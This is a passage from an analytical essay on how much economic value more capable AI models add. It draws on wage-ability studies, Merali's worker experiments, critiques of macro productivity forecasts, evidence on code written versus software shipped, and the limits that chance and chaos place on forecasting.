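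Critics reply that much of the causation runs from national income to test scores. Rich countries can afford better food, health care and schools, all of which raise scores, and good government could raise both income and scores. In Terviö's Finnish records, the average score on the nine-point scale rose from 5.05 for men born in 1962 to 5.87 by the time the army recalibrated the scale in the mid-1990s. That rise is equivalent to about 6 IQ points in roughly 13 years of births. Genes can't have changed much in that time, so something about life in Finland must have raised the scores. Scores for the poorest countries also often come from small or unrepresentative samples.

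The average may also not be the right thing to measure. *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems* cites research finding that the most able 5% of a population had a disproportionate influence on innovation and national income. Comparisons between countries can't easily separate these explanations, because there are fewer than 200 countries and they differ in many ways. Jones's spillovers are plausible, but nobody has a reliable estimate of their size.

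### From people to machines

Human ability covers a narrow range when measured by pay. At 20% per standard deviation, a man at the 98th percentile of ability earns about twice as much as a man at the 2nd. Many different curves fit this range about equally well. If earnings are 1 at average ability and at first rise by 0.18 per standard deviation, then at two standard deviations above average they would be 1.43 on an exponential curve, 1.36 on a straight line, and 1.30 on a curve that levels off toward a ceiling of 2. At ten standard deviations above average, they would be 6.0, 2.8 and 1.8. No one is that far above average, and a scale that ranks people has no meaning there, but AI systems may well go beyond the human range. The lack of a plateau among people is decent evidence against a ceiling just above average human ability, but it doesn't show whether there is one much higher.

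Wages are also a poor measure of output. Inventors usually receive only a small part of what their inventions are worth to others, and invention depends heavily on ability. Terviö reports a Finnish study by Aghion and colleagues in which about 7% of the men with the highest score on a test of visual reasoning became inventors, against less than 1% of those below the median. Wages can also overstate output. Böhm and colleagues, in *Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart*, found that pay in Swedish finance had risen steeply while the ability of its workers had not improved. They conclude that these workers were capturing rising rents, meaning income beyond what it would take to keep them in the job.

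Able people earn more largely because they get into different jobs. When Bastani and colleagues compared men with the same education and occupation, the association between ability and labor earnings shrank by about 85%. Part of that drop reflects the value of training, but it also suggests that a cleverer person in the same job doesn't earn much more. If output follows the same pattern, smarter AI would add economic value mainly by taking on new tasks, as in Benjamin Jones's model. Psychologists also interviewed the Swedish conscripts to rate traits such as social maturity and emotional stability, and these ratings predicted labor earnings about as well as cognitive ability did. An AI system with the same test score as a successful worker may lack the other traits that help the worker succeed.

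The biggest difference is that an AI system can be copied. A brilliant surgeon can perform only so many operations, so most patients have to see someone else. When a developer improves a model, every customer can have the better version, so even a small gain per task can add a lot of output in total. But copying would remove the scarcity that makes brilliant surgeons expensive, and most of the benefit would go to customers. The wages of gifted people are therefore a bad guide to what AI companies will earn, and they probably understate what a very able system could add to output.

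## Experiments that gave workers stronger and weaker models

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) randomly assigned workers models of different strength, and later repeated the design with other professions. This design can estimate how much more the same person would produce with a smarter assistant, which is closer to what happens when a firm upgrades its AI. Wage studies can't do this because they compare different people, and most experiments with AI at work can't because they compare workers who have a model with workers who have none. Both of Merali's experiments were preregistered, meaning the plan was recorded before the results came in. The main proxy for a model's intelligence is its training compute.

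### Translators

In the first experiment, 300 professional translators worked from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translated one short text unaided and then five more, at about ten minutes apiece, either with one of 13 language models or without AI. Three experienced translators graded each result on a seven-point scale, and an average grade of 6 or more earned a bonus.

Translators with any of the models took 31% less time on average than those without one, and stronger models helped more. For each tenfold increase in a model's training compute, translators took 12.3% less time, their grades rose by 0.25 points (0.18 standard deviations), and their earnings per minute, including bonuses, rose by 16.1%.

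These are steeply diminishing returns to compute. The 12.3% is a saving of 51 seconds divided by the average time. Merali also fitted the logarithm of time, which implies a saving of about 9%, or an elasticity of speed with respect to compute of roughly 0.04 (calculated here from the paper's coefficients). At that rate, doubling a model's training compute makes the translator who uses it about 3% faster. The same results would look close to linear if plotted against Ho and colleagues' capability score, which tracks the logarithm of compute, because the models covered only a little more than a hundredfold range of compute.

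The gains also depended on who was using the model. Merali split the translators by how long they took on the unaided text. For each tenfold increase in compute, the slower half cut their time by 21.1% (about 90 seconds) and the faster half by 4.9% (about 21 seconds). Both percentages seem to be based on the whole sample's average time, and the slower half presumably took longer to begin with. Relative to each group's own time, the gap is therefore probably less than fourfold, but it is still large, since translators who are already quick have little time left for a better model to save.

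### Consultants, analysts and managers

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), a second paper with the same main title, tested longer and more varied work. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks such as analyzing a test of four website designs, choosing a steel supplier for a construction bid, or planning a cosmetics company's response to a viral complaint. Most came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, and about 90% of applicants failed the screening. The 13 models ranged from Llama-2 to GPT-5, according to *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts* (2026), Merali's summary of the results. Tasks took 26 minutes on average and paid $15 each, or $30 if an expert grader gave the work at least 5 out of 7.

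Each year of model progress was associated with about 8% less time per task (p ≈ 0.04), and each tenfold increase in compute with about 6% less (p ≈ 0.31). The compute estimate is very imprecise, with a standard error that implies a 95% confidence interval from 16% less time to 6% more. Merali attributes 56% of the annual improvement to extra compute and 44% to better algorithms, but the compute effect could easily be zero, so the estimates can't support such an exact split.

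The 8% estimate has a different weakness, because its regression includes people who had no AI and treats them as if they had used a model released in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. If AI saves time at all, these people will be slower than the rest, so the fitted line would slope downward even if every model saved the same amount of time. The compute estimate avoids this problem by including only people who used AI, but we can't distinguish it from zero.

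Including people without AI in the regression can make a large difference to the results. On tasks that needed no outside tools, grades rose by 0.38 points per year of model progress when the regression included them, but grades didn't rise with compute among AI users alone. Part of this difference may come from newer models having better algorithms as well as more compute, but Merali doesn't report the annual trend for AI users alone.

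Gains were smaller on tasks that needed tools, such as building a project timetable in a spreadsheet. AI raised earnings on these tasks by $0.34 a minute, which could easily be chance, compared with $1.58 on analysis and writing. But the models could only exchange text with the worker, who had to build the timetable by hand. An agent that can open the spreadsheet itself might do much better. There is also little evidence that tool-based work benefits less from model progress. The annual time savings were 4.8% for tasks with tools and 10.7% for tasks without, but Merali's regressions with a full set of controls imply 9.6% and 10.5%.

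Half-hour tasks also leave out projects that take days and fail if any step goes wrong. If Kremer's O-ring argument applies to AI, a stronger model should have its biggest advantage on these projects. *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts* announces experiments on longer tasks and a permanent panel of professionals who will repeat a set of tasks whenever a major model comes out.

### Better models, same grades

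The most surprising result is that people using AI produced work of about the same quality whichever model they had. On the analysis and writing tasks, their grades averaged about 4.35, compared with 3.52 for people without AI. Merali also had experts grade what the models produced by themselves, and those grades did rise with compute, by 0.51 points for each tenfold increase. The best models averaged above 6.

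People improved the work of the weaker models, which scored 3.3 to 3.7 alone, but worsened the work of the strongest, which scored 5 to 6 alone. The fitted line for the models alone reaches 4.35 at about 5 × 10²⁴ operations of training compute. The largest models in the translation experiment were trained with more compute than that.

The line for people with AI may not be flat. Its slope is −0.03 points per tenfold increase in compute, with a standard error of 0.155, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.33 to 0.27. This interval excludes the models' own slope of 0.51 but barely includes the 0.25 that Merali found for translators. We can be fairly confident that the consultants, analysts and managers lost around half of the models' improvement or more, but much less confident that they lost all of it.

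Merali suggests that people aim for an acceptable standard and then stop. This would explain why a better draft didn't lead to a better final version, but not why people made good drafts worse. Handing in a strong model's answer unchanged would have taken almost no effort, and a grade of 5 or more would have doubled their pay. Perhaps they couldn't tell that the answer was better than what they would have written. Or perhaps they never saw such an answer, because the models working alone got the full task as a prompt, whereas a worker might only ask for help with a paragraph. Participants rated how much they used the model at 3.59 out of 5, so many of them probably did a good part of the work themselves. *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts* describes the mechanism as unknown and the experiment as not designed to find it.

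Some participants may also have used a different model from the one they were given. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tested language models on the standard tasks economists use to measure effort, and warns that such tasks may instead measure access to a capable AI. Merali's website monitored the assigned model, but someone assigned Llama-2 could presumably have opened a better chatbot in another window. If enough people did so, grades would look similar across models even if stronger models helped. This is speculation, and the low grades of the group without AI suggest that cheating wasn't widespread in that group.

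*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) proposes that people also misuse advice by treating the AI's advice as independent of their own judgment, so they double-count the information they share with it. In this model, a weak AI does harm if the person already has most of its information, and a strong enough AI helps. Merali's participants gained from weak models and spoiled the work of strong ones, so double-counting is unlikely to be the main reason for their results.

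### How often people hold back a stronger model

Other experiments suggest that the problem is common. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The second comparison is less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone.

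The benefit of combining a person with an AI seems to depend a great deal on which is stronger. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in the same team's 2024 review of mostly older kinds of AI, the combination beat the stronger of the two alone by 0.46 standard deviations when that was the person, but fell short by 0.54 when it was the AI. The paper also describes a trial in which doctors scored 74% on diagnostic reasoning without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

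*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) provides a counterexample. It analyzes the answers of 667 people to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Working alone, people got 55.5% right, the small model Llama-3.1-8B got 39%, and GPT-4o got 71%. Llama raised people's scores by 16 percentage points and GPT-4o raised them by 24, so people with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. GPT-4o scored 32 points higher than Llama, but people using it scored only about 8 points higher than people using Llama, or about a quarter of the difference between the models. Even that 8-point difference is uncertain, because the estimates for the two gains overlap.

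Workers may benefit more from a better model on a multiple-choice question, where they can adopt a good answer whole, than on a 400-word memo, where they have many chances to rewrite a good sentence. The user's skill also matters. Riedl and Weidmann found that the people who did best alone were not always the ones who did best with AI, and that people who were better at inferring what the AI knew worked with it more effectively. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI divided the work, and smaller benefits for crowdworkers, a group that resembles Merali's Prolific participants. These are correlations across very different studies, but they suggest that grades stayed flat partly because of how people used the models. A firm might get more from an upgrade if it trained its staff or gave the AI whole sections of a report.

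### When the AI works alone

A firm could also remove the person from tasks that the AI does better. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 models on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US government's catalog of occupations. Workers with relevant experience gave over 60,000 ratings, and an answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

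Newer models did better than older ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks, while larger models beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks. Mertens and colleagues found little sign of whole groups of tasks suddenly becoming possible, which is mild evidence against the idea that AI's abilities advance in jumps. If the trend continues, they expect success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030.

The value of these abilities could still jump. If 70% of a model's answers are good enough, someone has to find the other 30%, and this person may be no better at judging them than Merali's participants were. In Demirer, Horton and colleagues' model of chained tasks, much of the time saving comes only when the worker can stop checking every step.

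The tests were also easier than real work in that each prompt contained all the information the task required, and Mertens and colleagues left out work that involves opening files or going back and forth with other people. They kept only tasks on which GPT-4 estimated that AI could save at least 10% of the time. Their success rates measure what models can do when someone has already prepared the job, not how much firms use them.

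### From task time to American productivity

Merali also uses the experiments to forecast productivity across the American economy. The method comes from *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), the source of the estimate of about 0.7% over ten years that Erdil disputes. It relies on Hulten's theorem, under which total factor productivity (the output growth that measured labor and capital don't explain) rises when a small part of the economy becomes cheaper to run. The increase equals that part's share of the economy times the percentage saving. If bookkeeping makes up 2% of the economy and gets 10% cheaper, productivity rises by 0.2%.

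Acemoglu's estimate multiplies four numbers:

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.7%

The first two factors are the share of tasks that AI can affect and the share of those on which it is profitable. The last two are the 27% that firms save on labor costs, which is the average from two early experiments, and labor's 57% share of the cost of these tasks. Multiplied together, these last two give the 15% cost saving that Erdil cites. The result in Acemoglu's first draft was 0.71%, or only about 0.07% a year, as Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) points out.

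The second of Merali's papers has only three factors:

0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 ≈ 19.9%

This is about 28 times Acemoglu's estimate. Expected progress in the models accounts for only a factor of 2.2, although *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts* says that the framework produces the number "just by incorporating scaling". Most of the increase comes from two other changes. Dropping the 23% multiplies the estimate by 4.3, and replacing the productivity gain of 27% with the new experiment's 81.3% multiplies it by 3.

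Merali drops the 23% because it came from a study of computer vision, where firms may have to buy cameras and other equipment. Running the language models for all the translators together cost less than a dollar, which is a good argument that running costs won't keep firms from using them. But a firm must also connect the model to its records, reorganize the work and check the results, and Mertens and colleagues note that such costs could be substantial, especially for smaller firms. The right factor is probably between 0.23 and 1.

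The 175% is a bigger problem, because it is a productivity gain and the formula requires a cost saving. A worker who becomes 175% more productive does 2.75 times as much in an hour, so the same work takes 36% of the time and the saving is 64%. The two measures are close for small changes (a 10% productivity gain is a 9% saving), but a saving can't exceed 100%. Even if labor on every affected task became free, Acemoglu's formula would give only 0.199 × 0.57, or 11.3%. With a saving of 64%, it gives 7.2%. The earlier forecast of 6.9% from the translation experiment has a smaller error of the same kind, because it used a productivity gain of about 61%. That is a saving of 38%, which gives a corrected forecast of 4.3%.

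One could defend the larger number by arguing that Hulten's theorem holds only for small changes. After a big change, people buy more of what has become cheaper, which adds to the gain. If workers can move freely between tasks, the CES formula, applied to labor on the affected tasks and everything else, implies that a 175% productivity gain on those tasks raises total output by 9.7% if σ is 0.5, 12.2% if σ is 1, and 19.9% if σ is 2. Merali's formula is therefore exactly right if σ is 2, which would make the tasks that AI speeds up good substitutes for the rest of the economy. The paper offers no evidence that they are, and if they are complements, the gain is about half as large.

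The starting figure of 81.3% is also too high. It is a gain of $0.56 a minute divided by $0.69. The $0.69 is the constant in a regression with controls, so it applies only to one reference group of workers and tasks. The simple averages in the same table are $0.98 without AI and $1.47 with it, a gain of 50%.

Even 50% is hard to reconcile with how long people took. Average time fell by 6%, from 1,600 seconds to 1,499, and by about 9% after controls, but neither difference is statistically significant. The figures differ because an average of earnings per minute gives a lot of weight to very fast workers. Suppose ten people each take 25 minutes to earn $15, which is $0.60 a minute, and AI lets one of them finish in 3 minutes. That person now earns $5 a minute, which raises the group's average by 73%, to $1.04. But the group's total time falls by only 9%, and so does the bill for an employer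 who pays by the hour.

Some of Merali's choices make the forecast too low. The starting figure is an average over all 13 models, including some very weak ones. The calculation uses five years of progress, the midpoint of the ten-year forecast, and leaves out improvements in quality. Like Acemoglu's estimate, it also leaves out AI's effect on research, which *Contra Acemoglu on AI* treats as one of the most important economic effects.

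The first two rows of this table are published estimates. The others are recalculations that keep Acemoglu's formula and change one or two assumptions.

| Assumptions | Saving in labor cost | Productivity gain over the decade |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 27% | 0.7% |
| Merali, with the productivity gain in place of a saving | 175% | 19.9% |
| The same gain converted to a saving | 64% | 7.2% |
| The same, profitable on 23% of tasks | 64% | 1.7% |
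| The same gain with ten years of model progress, profitable on all tasks | 76% | 8.6% |
| Starting from the 9% fall in average time, five years of progress | 40% | 4.5% |
| The same, profitable on 23% of tasks | 40% | 1.0% |

Most of these results are still well above Acemoglu's, so Merali is probably right that a forecast should allow for better models. But how much to allow depends heavily on the 8% a year. The version that starts from the fall in average time and treats AI as profitable on all affected tasks gives 4.5% with further model progress, but would give only 1.0% without it. The 8% comes from the regression that counts people without AI as users of a 2022 model. A firm that already uses AI needs to know how much time the next model will save compared with the current one. The experiment's best evidence on that is the compute estimate, which is compatible with no saving.

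## Software: how much extra code becomes extra products

Merali's experiments end when a worker hands in a finished task. In software, researchers can follow the work past that point, because programmers record nearly every change they make and app stores record what people download. Programming is also the job in which AI has advanced furthest, so if big gains in AI ability bring equally big gains in output anywhere, they should in software.

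### From code to release

Most developers keep their code on the website GitHub. A programmer saves a set of related changes as a commit, then proposes adding one or more commits to the product by submitting a pull request. Colleagues review the pull request before adding it. From time to time, the team packages the product as a numbered release. Someone also has to decide what to build and to test that it works.

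Suppose a release takes 30 working days, 10 for writing code and 20 for everything else. If AI makes the writing ten times faster, the release takes 21 days, and further speedups in writing can save at most one more day. Even with instant code, the team can ship only 1.5 times as many releases a year. If AI makes the writing ten times faster and also halves the time for everything else, a release takes 11 days, and the team can ship 2.7 times as many.

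### What happened to 100,000 developers

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of the gain remains after each step. They combined public GitHub records of more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's data on who used its coding tools. The tools span three generations: autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types; interactive agents, which write and edit code while the programmer watches; and autonomous agents, which take on a whole task and submit a pull request.

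Adopters may differ from other developers, and people often try a new tool when they are about to be busy. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with someone who never adopted the tool but was similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when secret use of AI was less of a problem. They tracked each person's weekly output relative to that person's own earlier average, and took the difference between the two as the tool's effect. They did this separately for six measures, from lines of code to releases. The drop in the effect from one measure to the next shows how much of the gain is lost at that stage. These are the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

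| Measure | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Output with all three (1 = before AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | 1.3 |

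The last column adds up the three effects, which gives the study's headline result that AI raised coding activity by 180% but releases by only 30%.

That comparison somewhat exaggerates the loss. The 180% includes commits by autonomous agents, which can't publish a release themselves, so the study counts their effect on releases as zero. With interactive agents alone, commits rose 109% and releases 20%. The 109% is also an average of individual percentage changes, so a hobbyist who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as a professional who goes from 20 to 40. The least active quarter of developers made 217% more commits, and the most active quarter made 62% more. Weighting each quarter by how much it coded beforehand gives an increase of only about 70%.

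The figure for releases is less certain than the one for commits. It covers only developers who had published a release in the weeks before adoption, about one in six of the Claude Code users. Claude Code raised their releases by 29%, while the estimates for GitHub's interactive agent and OpenAI's Codex are close to zero. Each release can also contain more changes. If pull requests rise 2.5-fold and releases 1.3-fold, the average release contains nearly twice as many changes. A team that publishes on the first of every month would show no increase in releases even if its product improved much faster.

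Some of the measured effect could still come from enthusiasm rather than AI. To check this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on Docker, a popular programming tool that doesn't use AI, and found a lasting 23% rise in commits. Even if bias inflated the estimate for interactive agents by that much, most of the rise would remain.

### Does extra code hit a ceiling?

Demirer and colleagues also use these losses to estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ, between code and human effort. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human work, using the CES formula. If the previous stage's output is multiplied by A and people do no extra work, this stage's output is multiplied by

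[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where θ is the percentage by which a stage's output initially rises when the previous stage's output rises by 1%. They fitted the formula to autocomplete, which helps only with writing code, and got θ ≈ 0.75 and σ ≈ 0.25. Code and human effort would then be very strong complements.

With those values, the formula turns autocomplete's 3.3-fold increase in lines of code into 54% more files, 30% more commits and eventually 9% more releases, all fairly close to the measured effects. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise releases by only about 9%. On this estimate, autocomplete in 2022 had already achieved nearly all the possible gain from writing code faster.

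The low value of σ depends heavily on the count of lines, because the gain shrinks most between lines and files. AI tends to write long-winded code, so padding may explain some of that drop. Demirer and colleagues reply that programmers accept or reject each autocomplete suggestion, which limits the padding but probably doesn't eliminate it. If we start from files instead, σ = 1 and θ = 0.7 fit about as well. These values predict increases of 33%, 22%, 15% and 10% at the four later stages, compared with measured increases of 36%, 11%, 14% and 10%. When σ = 1, output has no ceiling. The data are therefore good evidence that gains shrink on the way to a release, but they provide little evidence about whether gains eventually stop.

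### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

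AI may not have caused all of the increase. By comparing developers who used AI with coworkers who didn't in the same month, He and colleagues estimated that AI had multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once in early 2026, and could have come from better models or something else. Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code projects started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, though this difference could be due to chance.

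Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. Even if the spending caused the entire increase in pull requests, the elasticity of pull requests with respect to spending would be only about 0.18.

Human reviewers could not keep up with the extra code. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while AI reviewed 84%, up from 19%. People also reviewed less closely, commenting on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%.

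Despite this, the share of pull requests that only undid an earlier change did not rise. This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It is much weaker evidence against slower problems, such as code that works today but nobody understands well enough to change next year.

### Why the amount of code is a poor measure of value

The share of code that AI writes doesn't measure how much more a company produces that its customers want. Claude now writes 90% of its own code, according to Anthropic's October 2026 stock market filing, as reported in LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). But an engineer who lets Claude type code that the engineer would otherwise have typed raises that share without adding any output. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United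 States, but that this had raised programmers' output of code by only 3.6%. Added code is also a poor measure of value, because among the developers Demirer and colleagues studied, a 17-fold increase in lines of code came with only 30% more releases.

Nolan reported that Anthropic's revenue rose to $17 billion in the third quarter, but revenue also depends on how many customers the company has. Some of Anthropic's code will probably be useful later, by helping to build a better model. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the filing to mean that the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI. If the plan works, counting today's code or today's releases would miss much of the benefit.

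One way around the problem is to hold the task constant and measure the time it takes. METR (2026) began a trial in August 2025 with 57 experienced open-source developers, who submitted more than 800 tasks from their own projects. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. AI cut the time by an estimated 18% for developers who had also taken part in METR's previous trial, and by an estimated 4% for new recruits. Both 95% confidence intervals include zero, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second.

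These are probably underestimates, because between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and others refused to take part. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and found a 12% speedup on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. Even so, the trial's results are far below the doubling of commits on GitHub. The tools have improved since the trial, but part of the gap probably exists because developers with AI take on work they would otherwise have skipped.

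### Review, choice of work and demand

Review is the most obvious bottleneck. He and colleagues found that AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval than others of similar size by the same developer. But review did not stop the company from doubling its output, because managers handed much of the reviewing to machines. A firm can loosen this limit if it is willing to accept some risk to quality, though a bank or a hospital might be less willing.

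Choosing what to build may be harder to speed up. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, mostly programmers and researchers, about how AI had changed their work. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. METR had expected such a gap because people use AI for jobs that have become easy, such as building an interactive dashboard for data that didn't need one. When code takes less work to write, people still do the most valuable projects first, so the extra ones are worth less.

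Both survey figures may be too high. In METR's first trial, in early 2025, developers overestimated the time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who know that result well, reported the smallest gains in the survey. The gap between the speed and value figures is more believable than either figure, since the same people answered both questions.

Whether people use the extra products depends on demand. Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in four marketplaces. Apple's App Store received 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. The number of new apps in Google's store recovered modestly from a long decline, and the number on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, changed little. But in none of the four did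 total use of each month's new apps rise, as measured by ratings or downloads in their first three months.

The new apps may be worse, or people may have no more time for apps than before. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which. Smarter models could help with the first problem by making better apps. But if people's time is the limit, smarter models would mostly help developers take users from each other.

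Demirer and colleagues also argue that the new apps haven't even helped people find ones that suit them better, because a growing share attract almost nobody. On Apple's store, the share with at least ten ratings after three months fell from about 21% to 14%. That argument is less convincing. The number of new apps roughly doubled, so the number that found at least a small audience probably went up. An app built for a family or a small club can also be useful without ten ratings. And the data leave out software that companies write for their own use, where companies may have a long list of features they want and attracting users matters less.

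### Are newer models taking over the later stages?

AI already helps with some of the steps between writing code and releasing a product. In Demirer and colleagues' model, a tool that only wrote code could raise releases by about 9% at most, but in practice interactive agents raised them by 20%. These agents also raised commits and pull requests by much more than the model predicts from extra code alone, which suggests that they help with steps such as summarizing changes and preparing them for review. Autonomous agents raised pull requests by 72% but commits by only 34%, because they submit pull requests themselves. At the company in He and colleagues' study, AI also took over much of the reviewing.

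In the 30-day example, once AI writes code ten times faster, a model that is better only at writing code can save at most one more day, while one that can be trusted to test and review can save up to 20. Demirer and colleagues therefore expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as AI takes on later steps of development, although deciding what to build and finding users may stay slow.

The evidence on whether each new model raises output is mixed. Demirer and colleagues found that among people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch, the tool's effect on commits fell and then leveled off under the models Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, but rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Autocomplete users in 2022, whose model didn't change, showed no such rise. Epoch AI found a similar pattern among 41 core contributors to OpenAI's Codex project, using AI judges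 to estimate how long each change would have taken without AI. The share of working days that produced more than an estimated 24 hours' worth of work rose from about 1% at the end of 2025 to 8% by the second quarter of 2026. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, since the engineers would have built less without AI.

He and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear extra gain for AI users after Opus 4.5 or two other model releases. Their test was weak because few developers at the company were still working without AI by then, and it could not detect improvements that reached everyone in the same month. The company's output rose steeply in early 2026, which would fit everyone starting to use a better model at once. But the sharp rise after Opus 4.5 was in commits, and neither study reports whether releases also rose.

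## Forecasting: where data and chance limit the value of intelligence

A software company can get past many of its bottlenecks by automating more of the work, but forecasting may have a limit that no firm can remove by reorganizing. No forecaster, however intelligent, can extract more information from data than the data contain. If experts already extract most of that information, AI could become far more intelligent than they are and still forecast only slightly better.

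### Three versions of the objection

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their version of the argument on irreducible error, the part of a prediction's error that no forecaster could remove with the available data. They treat chess as unusual because people play it far less well than a machine can. In many other areas, they think, chance makes the irreducible error large and human error is already close to it. They predict that AI won't be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans work in teams and use simple automated tools. The blogger Scott Alexander usually disagrees with them, but admits in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) that he has found no decisive refutation of this prediction.

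François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmark, argued in a series of posts in March 2026 that intelligence is "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", rather than something that can grow forever like height, as people picture it. An engine's efficiency has such a bound, since no engine can turn more than 100% of its fuel's energy into motion. A perfect mind could use only a quarter more information than people do if they already use 80% of what is available to them, but ten times as much if they use 10%. Chollet thinks smart people are near the bound and that further gains soon become marginal.

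Even with a bound on the ratio, more input can produce a greater result, just as an engine of fixed efficiency does more work with more fuel, and an AI can read far more than a person can. Chollet accepts that machines have advantages in speed and memory, but thinks people can get most of these from ordinary computers.

The investor Clifford Sosin describes reasoning as a way to fill the gaps between known facts. In mathematics, programming and most office work, the gaps are fairly regular and answers are easy to check, so a better reasoner can accomplish a lot. For example, an AI disproved the Jacobian conjecture without any new measurements. But much of the world consists of complex systems, where, Sosin argues, a smarter reasoner "doesn't produce new facts". A brilliant doctor who knows only a patient's temperature needs a blood test to tell which of several infections is causing the fever.

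### Chance and chaos

Forecasters often measure error with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the true probability is p and the forecast is f, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

A better forecaster can reduce only the second term. Suppose a candidate has a 0.7 chance of winning. A forecast of 0.6 has an expected score of 0.22, and a perfect forecast of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21, so the perfect forecast reduces the error by less than 5%. Returns also diminish as forecasts improve, because moving from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the expected score by 0.03 and moving from 0.6 to 0.7 lowers it by only 0.01.

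The perfect forecaster's lead would also take a long time to notice. The two forecasters would have to answer more than 300 questions like this one before the expected gap between them reached two standard errors, roughly the usual threshold for ruling out luck.

Chaos limits forecasts even if nothing happens by chance. In a chaotic system, tiny errors in our knowledge of the present grow exponentially. Suppose the error starts at e and doubles every two days, and the forecast is useless once the error reaches 32e. The forecast then lasts 10 days. Halving the initial error adds only two days, and a 20-day forecast requires an initial error 32 times smaller. Intelligence can reduce the initial error by making better use of existing measurements, but reducing it further requires more measurements.

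Some long-range forecasts are possible despite chaos. Meteorologists can often say six months ahead whether a strong El Niño is likely, even though they can't say that far ahead whether it will rain in Lima on a given day. Similarly, someone may be able to tell which countries are at risk of a coup without being able to predict its date.

### Weather forecasts from the same data

Weather is the standard example of a chaotic system, yet AI has improved weather forecasts without new satellites or weather stations. Both conventional and AI models start from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state. Conventional models then use the equations of physics to calculate what happens next, while AI models use patterns learned from decades of past weather.

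Google DeepMind's AI weather model GraphCast, published in 2023, was more accurate than the leading conventional model on about 90% of 1,380 combinations of weather variable, altitude and forecast range. It produced a ten-day forecast in less than a minute on a single machine. GenCast, published a year later, gives probabilities instead of a single forecast. It beat the best conventional system of that kind on 97% of 1,320 similar combinations. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs both conventional systems, put its own AI model into service in 2025 and reported gains of up to 20%.

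Meteorologists had refined the conventional models for decades and could check their forecasts every day. If even they had left information unused, experts in other fields may be further from the limit than they think. But the gains are modest, as expected in a chaotic system. In the example above, errors 20% smaller would extend the forecast by about 15 hours. Weather also suits machine learning unusually well because, unlike wars or elections, it has detailed records of the whole system for every few hours since the mid-20th century.

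### AI against expert forecasters

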